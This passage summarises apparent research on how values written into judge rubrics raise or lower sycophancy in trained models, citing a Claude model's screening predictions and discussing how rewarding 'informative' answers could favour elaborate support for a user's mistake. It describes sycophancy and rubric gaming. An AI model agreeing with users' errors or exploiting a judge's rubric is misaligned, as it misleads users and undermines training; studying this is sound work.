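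Among 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising self-expression or awareness of the user's context increased inappropriate agreement compared with the opposite rubric, while emphasising realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity, data responsibility or clinical precision reduced it.

Neither set included informativeness. The closest value was analytical thoroughness, one of the random 20, but the researchers don't list it among their examples of values that raised or lowered sycophancy. When they screened values before training, a Claude model rated thoroughness as a high risk if a judge gave it too much weight, and analytical rigour as one of the safest values. In a second check, the model predicted that a judge who prioritised educational thoroughness would choose the more sycophantic of two replies 55% of the time, tied for the lowest figure among 200 candidates. Both checks relied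 on one model's predictions about judges rather than on results from training.

The effect of rewarding informative answers would probably depend on how the rubric defined "informative". A judge that rewarded any useful-looking detail might favour an elaborate argument for the user's mistake. It would be more likely to favour a correction if the rubric rewarded accurate evidence against the user's view, where such evidence exists.
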